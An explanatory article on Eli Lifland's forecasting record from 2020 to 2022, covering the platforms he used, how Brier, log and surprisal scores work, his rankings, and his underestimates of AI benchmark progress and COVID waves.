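# Eli Lifland's retrospectives on his own forecasting record, 2020–2022

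## The posts, the platforms and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means using human reasoning, not a statistical model alone, to assign probabilities to future events. Much of it happens on public websites. An administrator writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, users enter probabilities, and the site scores everyone who took part once the answer is known. After a few years, a forecaster has a record that other people can check, as Eli Lifland does for 2020 to 2022. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how superintelligent AI might arrive, and people have since cited his forecasting results as a reason to take the scenario seriously.

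### The posts and their reception

Lifland set out most of the record himself in "Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020-2022", which he posted on his blog, Foxy Scout, and linked on the forum LessWrong on 21 July 2022. It covers his results on each platform and in a few tournaments, then mistakes he found interesting, mainly about AI benchmarks and COVID waves. His LessWrong posts, under the username elifland, also include "My Hypermind Arising Intelligence Forecasts and Reflections", from 26 September 2021, about his predictions for a contest on AI progress. Another of his posts, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the bottlenecks that keep crowd forecasts from influencing important decisions. In February 2022 he and the forecaster Misha Yagudin announced a prize for written-up forecasts on selected questions, with $2,000 for the winner.

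The scores in the retrospective are firmer evidence than the selection of lessons, because the websites computed the scores, while Lifland chose which tournaments and errors to discuss. He wrote that he would have liked to include more case studies but that the writing had already dragged on too long.

Lifland came to forecasting through *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner that he read around 2018. It describes the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments and found that some volunteers predicted world events consistently better than others. Atanasov (2023), in a chapter on the search for skilled forecasters, credits the project with showing how much a crowd's accuracy depends on finding and training good forecasters. Lifland made his first forecasts on GJOpen, the project's public successor, and then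 did little forecasting for a while. He took it up again because of COVID, forecasting fairly actively on Metaculus from March 2020. By the middle of that year he was also using GJOpen and Foretell, which later became INFER. Along with Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, he was one of the main founders of the forecasting team Samotsvety.

In the summer of 2022 Scott Alexander linked the retrospective on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, writing that Lifland "is generally considered a top forecaster" and that his advice was worth reading. Scene Wiki's *Eli Lifland*, an index page for the blog's archive, reproduces the item. Shortly afterwards, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For September 2022* (2022), Alexander called him "a star forecaster" when linking his response to *What We Owe The Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Lifland put the risk from AI at 35%, against MacAskill's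 3%. The reputation Lifland had earned on questions that had resolved lent weight to this estimate, which no platform had scored.

By April 2025, when Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on the blog as a co-author, his description of Lifland had become "a superforecaster who is ranked first on RAND's Forecasting initiative". Strictly, "superforecaster" is a title the Good Judgment organisation gives its own top performers. Lifland had earlier written in a LessWrong comment that he was not one in the trademarked sense, though he thought some people now used the word for anyone with a good general record. Another LessWrong user later urged him to write a new version of the retrospective for his website, arguing that he was becoming a public figure and that a clearer account of his record would make *AI 2027* more credible.

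### The platforms

Metaculus takes forecasts on yes-or-no questions and on continuous questions, where users spread probability over a range of numbers or dates. Users compete for points and leaderboard positions, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. In a letter about 2022, Gaia Dempsey, then its chief executive, listed Metaculus's work as public forecasts, a global community of forecasters and support for research.

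GJOpen, short for Good Judgment Open, is the public site of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Its questions are mostly about politics, economics and world affairs. Users can revise their probabilities while a question is open.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University started INFER in 2020 as a pilot called Foretell. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that the centre had drawn up three scenarios for the AI industry and for technology tensions between the United States and China, and wanted to use a crowd to look five years ahead. A University of Maryland laboratory that works for the Department of Defense then took the site over as INFER, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and RAND later ran it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme has ended, but a read-only archive keeps its leaderboards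 and 298 scored questions, covering 3,433 forecasters over seven seasons, so anyone can still look up Lifland's standing there.

Hypermind is a company that runs forecasting contests for clients. According to its *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, it worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2019 to forecast infectious disease outbreaks, pooling the estimates of hundreds of health professionals with those of its own best forecasters. Hypermind is part of Lifland's record because the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts there in 2021. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recounts that entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

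Manifold Markets works differently from the other four platforms. It is a prediction market that runs on play money called Mana. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the share price serves as the market's probability. They profit by finding prices that are wrong, and can ignore any question where the price already looks right. Lifland began trading actively there in February 2022.

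### Brier scores and log scores

The commonest measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better. It comes in two versions, and mixing them up makes a record unreadable. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the version that looks only at the event itself:

$$B = \frac{(q_1 - x_1)^2 + (q_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (q_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

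Here $n$ is the number of events, $q_1$ is the probability given to the first event, $x_1$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and so on. $B$ lies between 0 and 1. GJOpen uses the older version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", and runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event and it happens. The error on "yes" is 0.3 and the error on "no" is also 0.3, so the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Answering 50% every time scores 0.5 on this scale and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Lifland's average on GJOpen was 0.23, which is far better than answering 50% every time. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same score would be only barely better.

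Because the Brier score squares errors, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts from a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability given to the correct answer and higher is better. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability $p$, the expected score under this rule is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which rises until $p$ reaches 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is $2[0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2]$, which is smallest at exactly $p = 0.7$. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

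Even at that best point, though, the expected penalty is 0.42. In general, somebody who knows the true probability $p$ of each event should expect a score of $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.095 for events that are 95% likely. A low Brier score can therefore reflect either good judgment or easy questions. The units are also hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that Brier scores are in squared probabilities, and propose taking the square root of the score and subtracting it from one. On their index, always answering 50% earns 50%, and perfect foresight earns 100%. This index is easier to read, but a forecaster with easy questions still scores better.

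Relative Brier scores are meant to account for a question's difficulty by comparing a forecaster with the crowd on the same question. A negative score is better than the crowd's. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) calls this measure "Net Brier Points", and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) calls it the relative Brier score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists some of Lifland's results. He scored −0.43, much better than the crowd, on whether the Chinese politician Chen Min'er would sit on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022. He scored 0.16, worse than the crowd, on how many new H-1B work visas the biggest American technology companies would get. He scored 0.004 on whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Communist Party, presumably because almost everyone expected Xi to stay, which left little room to do better or worse than the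 crowd.

The result of this subtraction depends on what "the crowd" means. Both FAQs leave the formula to a separate help article. They define the crowd's forecast, at least initially, as the mean of all individual forecasts, but don't specify whether forecasters are compared with the score of that mean forecast or with a typical participant's score. Suppose three people give 40%, 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.72, 0.32 and 0.02, with a median of 0.32. Their mean forecast is about 63%, which scores 0.27. A fourth person who said 65% would score 0.245, which is 0.075 better than the median participant but only 0.024 better than the mean forecast. Averaging cancels some of the individual errors, so the mean forecast can never score worse than the participants' average score and usually scores better, which makes it harder to beat.

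Scores also depend on when people forecast. INFER counted only a forecaster's last entry of each day. In 2022 forecasters there could not withdraw from a question, but by 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative let them withdraw and receive no scores for later days. Someone who holds 70% for ten days and 95% for the next ten, on an event that then happens, gets ten daily scores of 0.18 and ten of 0.005, for an average of about 0.09. Someone who joins on the last day with 95% averages 0.005. Comparing each daily score with the crowd's on the same day removes much of that advantage, because the crowd has usually moved by the last day too.

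Lifland reported log scores for Metaculus. A log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The table shows log scores, calculated with natural logarithms, beside Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Probability given to the event | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log score, if it happens | Log score, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
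| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier score and the log score penalize confident errors differently. If a forecaster raises a probability from 99% to 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, barely changes. The log score falls from −4.61 to −6.91, and it has no lower limit.

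The log score also extends to continuous forecasts, where it uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. For a quantity between 0 and 100, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range has a curve of height 0.01. A second forecaster, who spreads it evenly between 40 and 60 and puts none elsewhere, has a curve five times as high in that range. The second forecaster scores about 1.6 points more than the first if the answer falls inside the range, but minus infinity if the answer is 61. A sensible forecaster therefore keeps a little probability on values that seem far-fetched.

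### Calibration and surprisal

Scores combine several qualities of a person's forecasts. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To chart it, a site sorts the person's forecasts into bins, such as all those near 70%, and plots the share of events in each bin that came true. If the person is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal at high probabilities and below it at low probabilities suggest underconfidence.

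Chance can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If 40 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the expected number that happen is 28, but anything from 25 to 31 would be unremarkable. Metaculus therefore draws a 50% confidence interval for each bin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should land inside that interval only about half the time, so a chart with twenty bins should show about ten misses.

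A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.5. Another forecaster gave 90% to fifty of the events, of which 45 happened, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five happened. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores better, at 0.18, because they distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution or discrimination, and a calibration chart shows it only indirectly, by how far the forecasts spread out from the middle.

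Continuous forecasts need another test, because there is no single probability to put in a bin. Metaculus uses surprisal, which it defines as the total probability a forecaster gave to values they thought more likely than the one that occurred. (In information theory, surprisal is the negative logarithm of an event's probability.) For example, a forecast of next month's rainfall might be a bell curve centred on 100 millimetres with a standard deviation of 10. If exactly 100 falls, no other value looked more likely, so the surprisal is zero. If 110 falls, every value between 90 and 110 looked more likely, and together those held about 68% of the probability, so the surprisal is about 68%. It is about 95% at either 80 or 120, because the measure ignores the direction of the error.

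A calibrated forecaster's surprisals should be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For example, the outcomes with a surprisal below 30% are the values the forecaster thought most likely, taken in order until they hold 30% of the probability. If the forecaster is calibrated, the actual result is among them 30% of the time. The same is true at any other level, so each five-point band should contain about 5% of the results, and the average surprisal should be 50%.

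However, the average alone can mislead, because a forecaster who is exactly right half the time and wildly wrong the other half would also average about 50%. The shape of the distribution matters too, above all between 95 and 100%, where a cluster of scores means that outcomes keep falling in ranges the forecaster had almost ruled out.

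## Scores and rankings: how well Lifland did

Lifland did better than the typical participant on most of the platforms he reviewed, and ranked first on INFER. His margin is harder to judge because each site compared him with a different crowd, mostly on questions he chose to answer, and some leaderboards count activity as well as accuracy.

### Metaculus

In July 2022 Lifland was 9th on Metaculus's overall leaderboard. He attributed this to having tried to predict on nearly every question for about a year. Gregory Lewis, himself a member of Samotsvety, explains in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023) that Metaculus points build up with activity, so even a newcomer more accurate than everyone else on the site would need a long time to reach the top. Metaculus later introduced leaderboards that rank accuracy against other forecasters and against chance, but Lifland's 9th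 place comes from the older system.

The log scores are a better measure of accuracy. On questions evaluated at closing time, Lifland's average was about the same as the community prediction's, and he was "pretty happy" with this. Someone who matches a pooled forecast has probably beaten most of the individuals behind it. But Metaculus usually shows users the community prediction, and anyone who copied it just before closing would match it too, so a tie is weak evidence that Lifland knew something the crowd didn't.

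Lifland wondered whether his yes-or-no forecasts were a little underconfident, noting that about 11 of the 20 intervals on his calibration chart contained their bin. These were 50% intervals, so perfect calibration would produce about 10, and anything from 8 to 12 would be ordinary. The count is therefore not evidence of underconfidence, which would show up only in the direction of the nine misses.

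His continuous forecasts had a clearer fault, with too many surprisals at both ends of the scale. The average was 46%, close to the 50% expected of a calibrated forecaster. Lifland guessed that the cluster between 0 and 5% came mostly from questions whose answer was effectively known before they closed. Such questions alone could explain the low average. If 8% of the answers were known in advance and the other surprisals were spread evenly, the average would be about 46%.

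He thought the other cluster, between 95 and 100%, reflected a real error, because the tails of his distributions were too thin and left too little room for unlikely results. He could recognize a near-certainty when a question asked about a single event, though, since almost all of his yes-or-no forecasts at 0–5% and 95–100% turned out right.

As a remedy, Lifland suggested adding a wide component with a low weight to cover "unknown unknowns". The earlier rainfall forecast was a bell curve centred on 100 millimetres with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster could give that curve 90% of the weight and the other 10% to a curve with the same centre but a standard deviation of 40. This change would lower the log score by about 0.08 points if exactly 100 millimetres fell, and raise it by about 3.8 points if 140 fell. It would improve the average score if results that far out turned up more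 than about once in fifty forecasts.

### GJOpen

Lifland's average Brier score on GJOpen was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters, which the site calculates over the same questions and periods he covered. Lewis calls the comparison a "fairly reliable single bit of information", because it shows whether someone beat the typical forecast. He puts much less weight on the size of the gap, which depends on the questions people pick.

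Lifland made the same point about his own result. He wrote that the difference was a bit inflated because he had sometimes acted on tips from other forecasters and chosen questions where the community seemed very wrong.

Choosing which questions to answer can double a forecaster's average lead over the crowd. Suppose each event in a set has a 20% chance of happening, and the crowd correctly says 20% for half of them but wrongly says 40% for the rest. A forecaster who always says 20% will tie with the crowd on the first half and beat it by an average of 0.08 on the second. Answering every question gives an average lead of 0.04, while answering only the questions the crowd got wrong gives a lead of 0.08. Finding the crowd's mistakes is also a skill, but if someone else points them out, that person deserves part of the credit.

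Lifland also posted a calibration chart for GJOpen. It drew on 964 forecasts across 139 questions, which the charting app turned into 3,293 data points, presumably by counting each possible answer separately. He thought it looked pretty good, with perhaps a slight tendency to rate events as more likely than they were. The chart is weaker evidence than 3,293 independent points would be, because he forecast each question about seven times on average, and all forecasts on a question share one outcome. If he gave an 80% chance seven times to an event that never happened, the chart would show seven misses for one mistake. A few questions like that could create the tendency he noticed.

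### INFER

Lifland's best ranking was on INFER, where he was first on the all-time leaderboard in July 2022. He was pleased because about 50 paid "pro forecasters" had taken part in the 2021 season. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked 397 people for that season and 152 for the one before.

INFER ranked people by their total relative Brier score, added up over all their questions. On his public page, the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 20 questions that closed between March 2022 and September 2023. Lifland beat the crowd on 12 of them and did worse on eight, for a total of about −1.05. The four best were:

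| Question | Relative Brier score |
|---|---|
| Would Chen Min'er be on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022? | −0.426 |
| How large would US trade with China be in 2021? | −0.268 |
| What share of Americans would have an unfavourable view of China in a 2022 Pew survey? | −0.263 |
| Would Hu Chunhua be on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022? | −0.195 |

These add up to about −1.15, which is more than the total. On the other 16 questions combined, Lifland did slightly worse than the crowd, by about 0.10. The 20 questions are also not fully independent, because four of them, including the ones about Chen and Hu, depended on a single reshuffle of the Chinese leadership.

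A forecaster with no edge, as likely to finish behind the crowd as ahead of it, would come out ahead on 12 or more of 20 questions about a quarter of the time, so luck alone could explain Lifland's result. The size of his scores is more favourable to him. He averaged about −0.053 per question, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 0.031. This suggests he had an edge, but 20 questions are too few to settle whether he did.

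By the same arithmetic, luck is a poor explanation for the GJOpen result. Even if his margins varied twice as much from question to question as they did on INFER, the standard error over 139 questions would be about 0.023, and the gap of 0.071 is about three times that. The main reason to doubt the result is that he chose which questions to forecast.

Eleven of the 20 INFER questions closed after Lifland published the retrospective, and they contributed about −0.57 to the total. So his lead didn't come from publishing at a lucky moment, though he may have made many of those forecasts before July 2022.

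### Samotsvety

Lifland's team won INFER's first two seasons. Samotsvety (2022) gives the team's 2020 score as −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team. Samotsvety has published two different sets of figures for 2021, one on a September 2022 version of its website and the other on a Samotsvety page with entries updated as late as 2024.

| 2021 season | September 2022 version | Later version |
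|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's score | −2.43 | −3.259 |
| Second-best team | −1.039 | −0.889 |
| Pro forecasters | 0.064 | −0.267 |
| Members' individual ranks | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th |

Samotsvety doesn't explain the change, but late-closing questions are a likely cause. Seven of the questions that the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists under Lifland's 2021 season closed between December 2022 and September 2023, after the first version went up, and they improved his own total by about 0.53. The team may also have started counting another member. The later version still names only Lifland, Yagudin and Sempere as the team, but it gives four individual ranks. One of these, 4th, is the rank it lists for Molly Hickman, who also forecasts with Samotsvety.

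Samotsvety also contradicts itself about Lifland's rank in 2020. Both versions list the three founders as 5th, 6th and 7th that season. Yagudin's profile lists him as 7th and Sempere's lists him in the top five, which leaves Lifland 6th. But Lifland's profile in the later version, dated February 2024, lists him as first in both seasons. Questions that closed late could have moved him up, but the other members' profiles show no sign that the rankings changed. Sixth is better supported, and would still put him in the top 4% of people ranked that season.

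On its home page, Samotsvety quotes Scott Alexander's view that the team won by "an absolutely obscene margin" and was about twice as good as the next-best team. Alexander took this as a sign of whom to trust. The win was decisive, but "twice as good" is misleading because the ratio compares the two teams' margins over the crowd, and a team can widen its margin by answering more questions. By the same calculation, Samotsvety was almost 15 times as good as its nearest rival in 2020, because that rival barely beat the crowd.

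The pro forecasters' scores also affect how impressive Lifland's first place looks. As a group, they did slightly worse than the crowd in the September 2022 figures and only modestly better in the later ones. The programme had invited some existing Foretell users and opened the remaining places to applicants with strong records on similar sites. Either the professionals were weaker opponents than their title suggests, or the crowd was hard to beat, which counts in Lifland's favour.

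### Manifold and the tournaments

Between February and July 2022, Lifland turned M\$1,000 of Manifold's play money into M\$8,420. This put him 13th on the profit leaderboard, and he thought his percentage return was among the highest. Atanasov notes that earnings are the core measure of performance in prediction markets, but traders can profit in different ways.

Some of Lifland's biggest profits came from moving prices on basketball markets to match the odds at real-money bookmakers. This took alertness, but it relied on the bookmakers' forecasts rather than his own. He made another large profit on a high school science competition whose market was badly mispriced and, for some reason, heavily traded. He considered the closest to a real forecasting success to be his bet that Carrick Flynn would lose the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn had many supporters in the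 effective altruism movement.

His tournament results varied much more:

| Tournament | Lifland's place, July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, Salk (COVID vaccines) | 1st |
| Metaculus, first COVID lightning round | 1st |
| Metaculus, second COVID lightning round | 12th |
| Metaculus, Forecasting AI Progress | 15th |
| Hypermind, Arising Intelligence 2022 | 70th of 146 |

Lifland thought 15th place in the AI Progress tournament was "not great", given how few people had predicted on each question. He called his Hypermind result slightly above average, though he and the crowd had both missed badly on two questions. Both tournaments were about AI, the subject on which people now most often cite his record. He doesn't seem to have picked the tournaments to flatter himself, since he left out the Economist 2021 tournament on Metaculus, where he placed second, according to Samotsvety's September 2022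 page.

A short tournament can't separate skill from luck very well. Lewis's results on GJOpen's question sets ranged from the top 0.1% to well below average. In his best set, he was closer to the right answer than the crowd on all twelve questions, often saying about 20% where the crowd said 40%, and none of the events happened. If each event had an independent 20% chance, the chance of none happening was only about 7%, so he was lucky even if his probabilities were right. In his worst set, he beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events, but a bad result on one question with a middling probability outweighed those gains. Lewis warns that counting someone's top finishes rewards overconfidence, because bold forecasts score best when they turn out right. Lifland's longer record on GJOpen and INFER makes his two first places more convincing.

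### What rankings reward besides accuracy

A forecaster's total score on INFER depends partly on how many questions they answer. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.05 per question will have a total of −1 after 20 questions and −2 after 40. Lewis describes a similar effect within each question on GJOpen's challenge leaderboards. The site scores every day and carries old forecasts forward, so people who usually beat the crowd gain more by entering as soon as a question opens. Lifland's 2021 season on INFER covered more than 40 questions, and part of his lead there came from answering so many.

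A forecaster can also rank high after answering very few questions. On the leaderboard for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* topic, nine of the top ten people had forecast three questions or fewer. One of them was third with a score of −0.764 on a single question, while somebody who had answered 19 was 16th with −0.393. Ranks are especially unstable early in a season. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Progress Open Thread* (2020), Sempere reported moving from second to first on Foretell after correctly predicting that China would not add an American company to a new trade blacklist before the US election, and that private messages from a Twitter hack would not leak. He finished that season fifth. Lifland's lead rests on too many questions for one lucky answer to explain it, although a handful of them accounted for most of it in the sample above.

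The choice of questions affects a forecaster's score relative to the crowd, even if the forecaster isn't looking for weak crowds to beat. Lewis gives the example of an event that the crowd puts at 2% and a better-informed forecaster at 8%. If 8% is right, the forecaster will still do worse than the crowd 92% of the time, by 0.012 on GJOpen's scale. The other 8% of the time, the forecaster will do better by 0.228, so the expected advantage is only 0.007. Someone who is good at spotting neglected risks would therefore get little credit for it, and answering such questions would dilute a strong average. Lewis also finds that GJOpen's political questions tend to attract weaker forecasters than its technical ones, so the same lead over the median can take more skill on one question than on another.

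Individual rankings can also reflect help from teammates. Samotsvety's founders finished in three consecutive places in 2020, and in September 2022 the team's members held the top four places on INFER's all-time leaderboard. They may simply have been equally good. But if they shared research and compared probabilities, as teammates normally do, each member's score partly reflects the others' work, and the four high ranks are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

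Comparing Lifland with his teammates gives a rough check on how exceptional he was. Samotsvety lists GJOpen results for 12 members, dividing each person's Brier score by the median for the questions they answered, so a lower ratio is better. Lifland, who ranked first on INFER, has a ratio of 0.76. Eight of the other 11 did better, including Yagudin at 0.67 and Sempere at 0.71. But the team is highly selected, and its members answered different questions at different times, so these ratios have the same weakness as the rankings. Researchers measuring forecasting skill usually adjust for the difficulty of the questions, as Atanasov describes, sometimes with statistical models that estimate difficulty and skill together. The figures Lifland reported don't adjust for difficulty except by comparing him with the crowd.

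## Mistakes on AI progress and COVID

Lifland's worst misses were underestimates. AI systems improved on exams much faster than he predicted, and Americans kept dying of COVID after he expected the waves to fade. He offered explanations for both errors, some more convincing than others.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Both were among the four benchmarks in the contest that Steinhardt commissioned from Hypermind in 2021.

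| Benchmark | Best score when the contest ran | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results fell in the far upper tail of the crowd's distribution. The crowd did better on the other two benchmarks, though systems improved somewhat faster than it expected at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

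In September 2021, Lifland wrote that he expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of AI development. He thought the MATH benchmark looked extremely challenging and doubted the crowd's median forecast of 52% accuracy for 2025. He disagreed less sharply about MMLU. Steinhardt had also found the 52% forecast for MATH startling but assumed the forecasters knew better than he did. Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring to them too much, since anyone could enter the contest.

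Lifland would have done better to defer to the crowd too. Barnett (2021), in *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The crowd's forecast was far too low, and Lifland's was even lower.

The size of the 2022 miss was partly a coincidence. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%, and Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The best score until then had been about 7%, so the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. The timing matters much less for the 2025 forecast, because Minerva came within two percentage points of the crowd's median three years early.

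### Hypermind's limits on forecasts

Hypermind capped the standard deviation of forecasters' distributions, and the cap varied by question. Lifland complained about this in September 2021, before any result was known. He told readers to look mainly at his medians, because he wanted to make all his forecasts much wider.

A cap like this can turn a moderate miss into an extreme one. If a forecaster centres a bell curve for MMLU on 57% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 90% interval ends at about 64%, and a result of 68% is far outside it. Doubling the standard deviation to 8 points would extend the interval to 70%, which includes the result.

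The complaint has some merit for MMLU. Lifland asked in his notes at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" But in July 2022, he gave only a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

Lifland hadn't used all the width Hypermind allowed him on the MATH forecast, so the cap doesn't explain his error. He thought he would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have added a wide, low-weight curve, as Metaculus allows. Still, he was 90% confident that the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile even then, and he called the prediction "quite poor".

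Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, Lifland's team, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The team used Elicit, a tool that put no limits on the shape of the distribution. Minerva's score of 50.3% in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026, and neither low pay nor the interface can account for this underestimate. To be consistent with that forecast, the team could have given at most a 25% chance to reaching 50.3% by June 2022, since the best score on a benchmark can only rise, and it would presumably have given a much lower one.

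The next year, the MMLU result was again far outside the Hypermind crowd's distribution, though the crowd's MATH forecast held up. At one point, its median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give 74.2%. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. Metaculus users did slightly better than him. All of these forecasters had seen Minerva by then, which was enough warning for some to correct their expectations, but not for Hypermind's crowd on MMLU.

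### Why the forecasts were too low

Lifland named two causes that applied to both benchmarks. One was that he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, drew so many of them to the field.

The history of MATH supports this. Owain Evans, an AI researcher who commented on Steinhardt's evaluation, recalled that when the forecasts were made, people had tried only two approaches: training GPT-2 on the problems, and showing GPT-3 a few worked examples. Neither approach used chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, or self-consistency, in which it attempts a problem many times and gives the most common answer. Minerva used both techniques. A forecaster in 2021 couldn't easily have named them, but could have allowed for the chance that someone would find similar ones.

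Lifland's other explanation was that he had neglected the base rate of fast progress on new language benchmarks. Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland added SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. Evans thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged he was speaking with hindsight.

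Two examples are too few to establish a base rate, however, especially when chosen after a surprise. Benchmarks on which AI improved quickly are easier to remember than those on which it didn't, and Lifland said he had seen no thorough analysis. The explanation is plausible, but he hadn't shown that a careful forecaster in 2021 would have found fast progress to be the norm.

A forecaster could have avoided the worst of the miss while still considering a big jump unlikely. Suppose someone had put 90% of their probability close to the crowd's 12.7% and spread the other 10% evenly between 15% and 95%. The actual result, 50.3%, would have fallen at about their 94th percentile. Lifland proposed the same remedy for the thin tails in his Metaculus forecasts.

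Steinhardt believed the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But he had no registered predictions from researchers to check this against, and later evidence suggested the opposite. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters initially put their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%. The tournament's AI experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps because more of them had already heard about Minerva.

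The superforecasters' weakness may be specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the same tournament, on several subjects, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. If this pattern holds generally, Lifland's results on Chinese politics and trade are a poor guide to how well he forecasts AI.

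### COVID waves and paper counts

Lifland consistently underestimated the COVID waves that followed the first one, especially once vaccines and earlier infections had made much of the population immune. He lost the most points, 212, on a Metaculus question about when the United States would pass one million COVID deaths. He had pushed his forecast as far towards the latest allowed date as he could, but the count reached a million in May 2022.

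He blamed a naive model of herd immunity. In the simplest version, each infected person would infect $R$ others if nobody were immune, and an epidemic shrinks once enough people have immunity. If immunity blocks a fraction $E$ of infections, the share of people who need it is

$$\frac{1 - 1/R}{E}$$

With $R = 3$ and $E = 0.95$, the threshold is 70%, which a vaccination campaign might reach. With $R = 6$ and $E = 0.8$, it is 104%, so the virus would keep spreading even if everyone were immunized. Lifland wrote that he hadn't allowed enough for increased transmission, which raises $R$, or for reinfections and variants that escape vaccines, which lower $E$.

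This explains why he didn't expect more waves, but only partly why he made the forecast about deaths. Vaccines reduce the risk of dying even when they fail to prevent infection, so someone could have expected large waves and still thought deaths would slow. Lifland must also have been wrong about how many people would remain vulnerable. He relied too heavily on his model, whatever it was, when he pushed his forecast to the edge of the range.

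Professional modellers made similar mistakes early in the pandemic. *2020 Forecasting in Review* quotes an evaluation of the COVID model built by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. In late March 2020, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside the model's 95% intervals, when about 5% should have. The institute later widened the intervals.

Lifland thought he should have studied past pandemics in more depth, and that he should be warier of simple models in which a problem fades permanently. His advice to himself about benchmarks was similar, since both times he had trusted his sense of how things worked over the record of similar cases. He was leading Metaculus's vaccine tournament when he wrote, so he wasn't bad at COVID questions in general.

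Another error was technical, a lapse in checking that reveals little about Lifland's judgment of AI. In at least one round of Metaculus's tournament on AI progress, he extrapolated the number of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, without adjusting for the time of year. If submissions run 20% above average in one season and 20% below it in another, a forecaster who projects the busy season's level onto the quiet one will overestimate by half. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier largely avoids this.

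### How he revised his AI forecasts

After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, from 2047 to 2033. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, 22 years before his original median and eight years before his revised one. A median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so 2025 may have been well within the range he expected, but his median was again too late.

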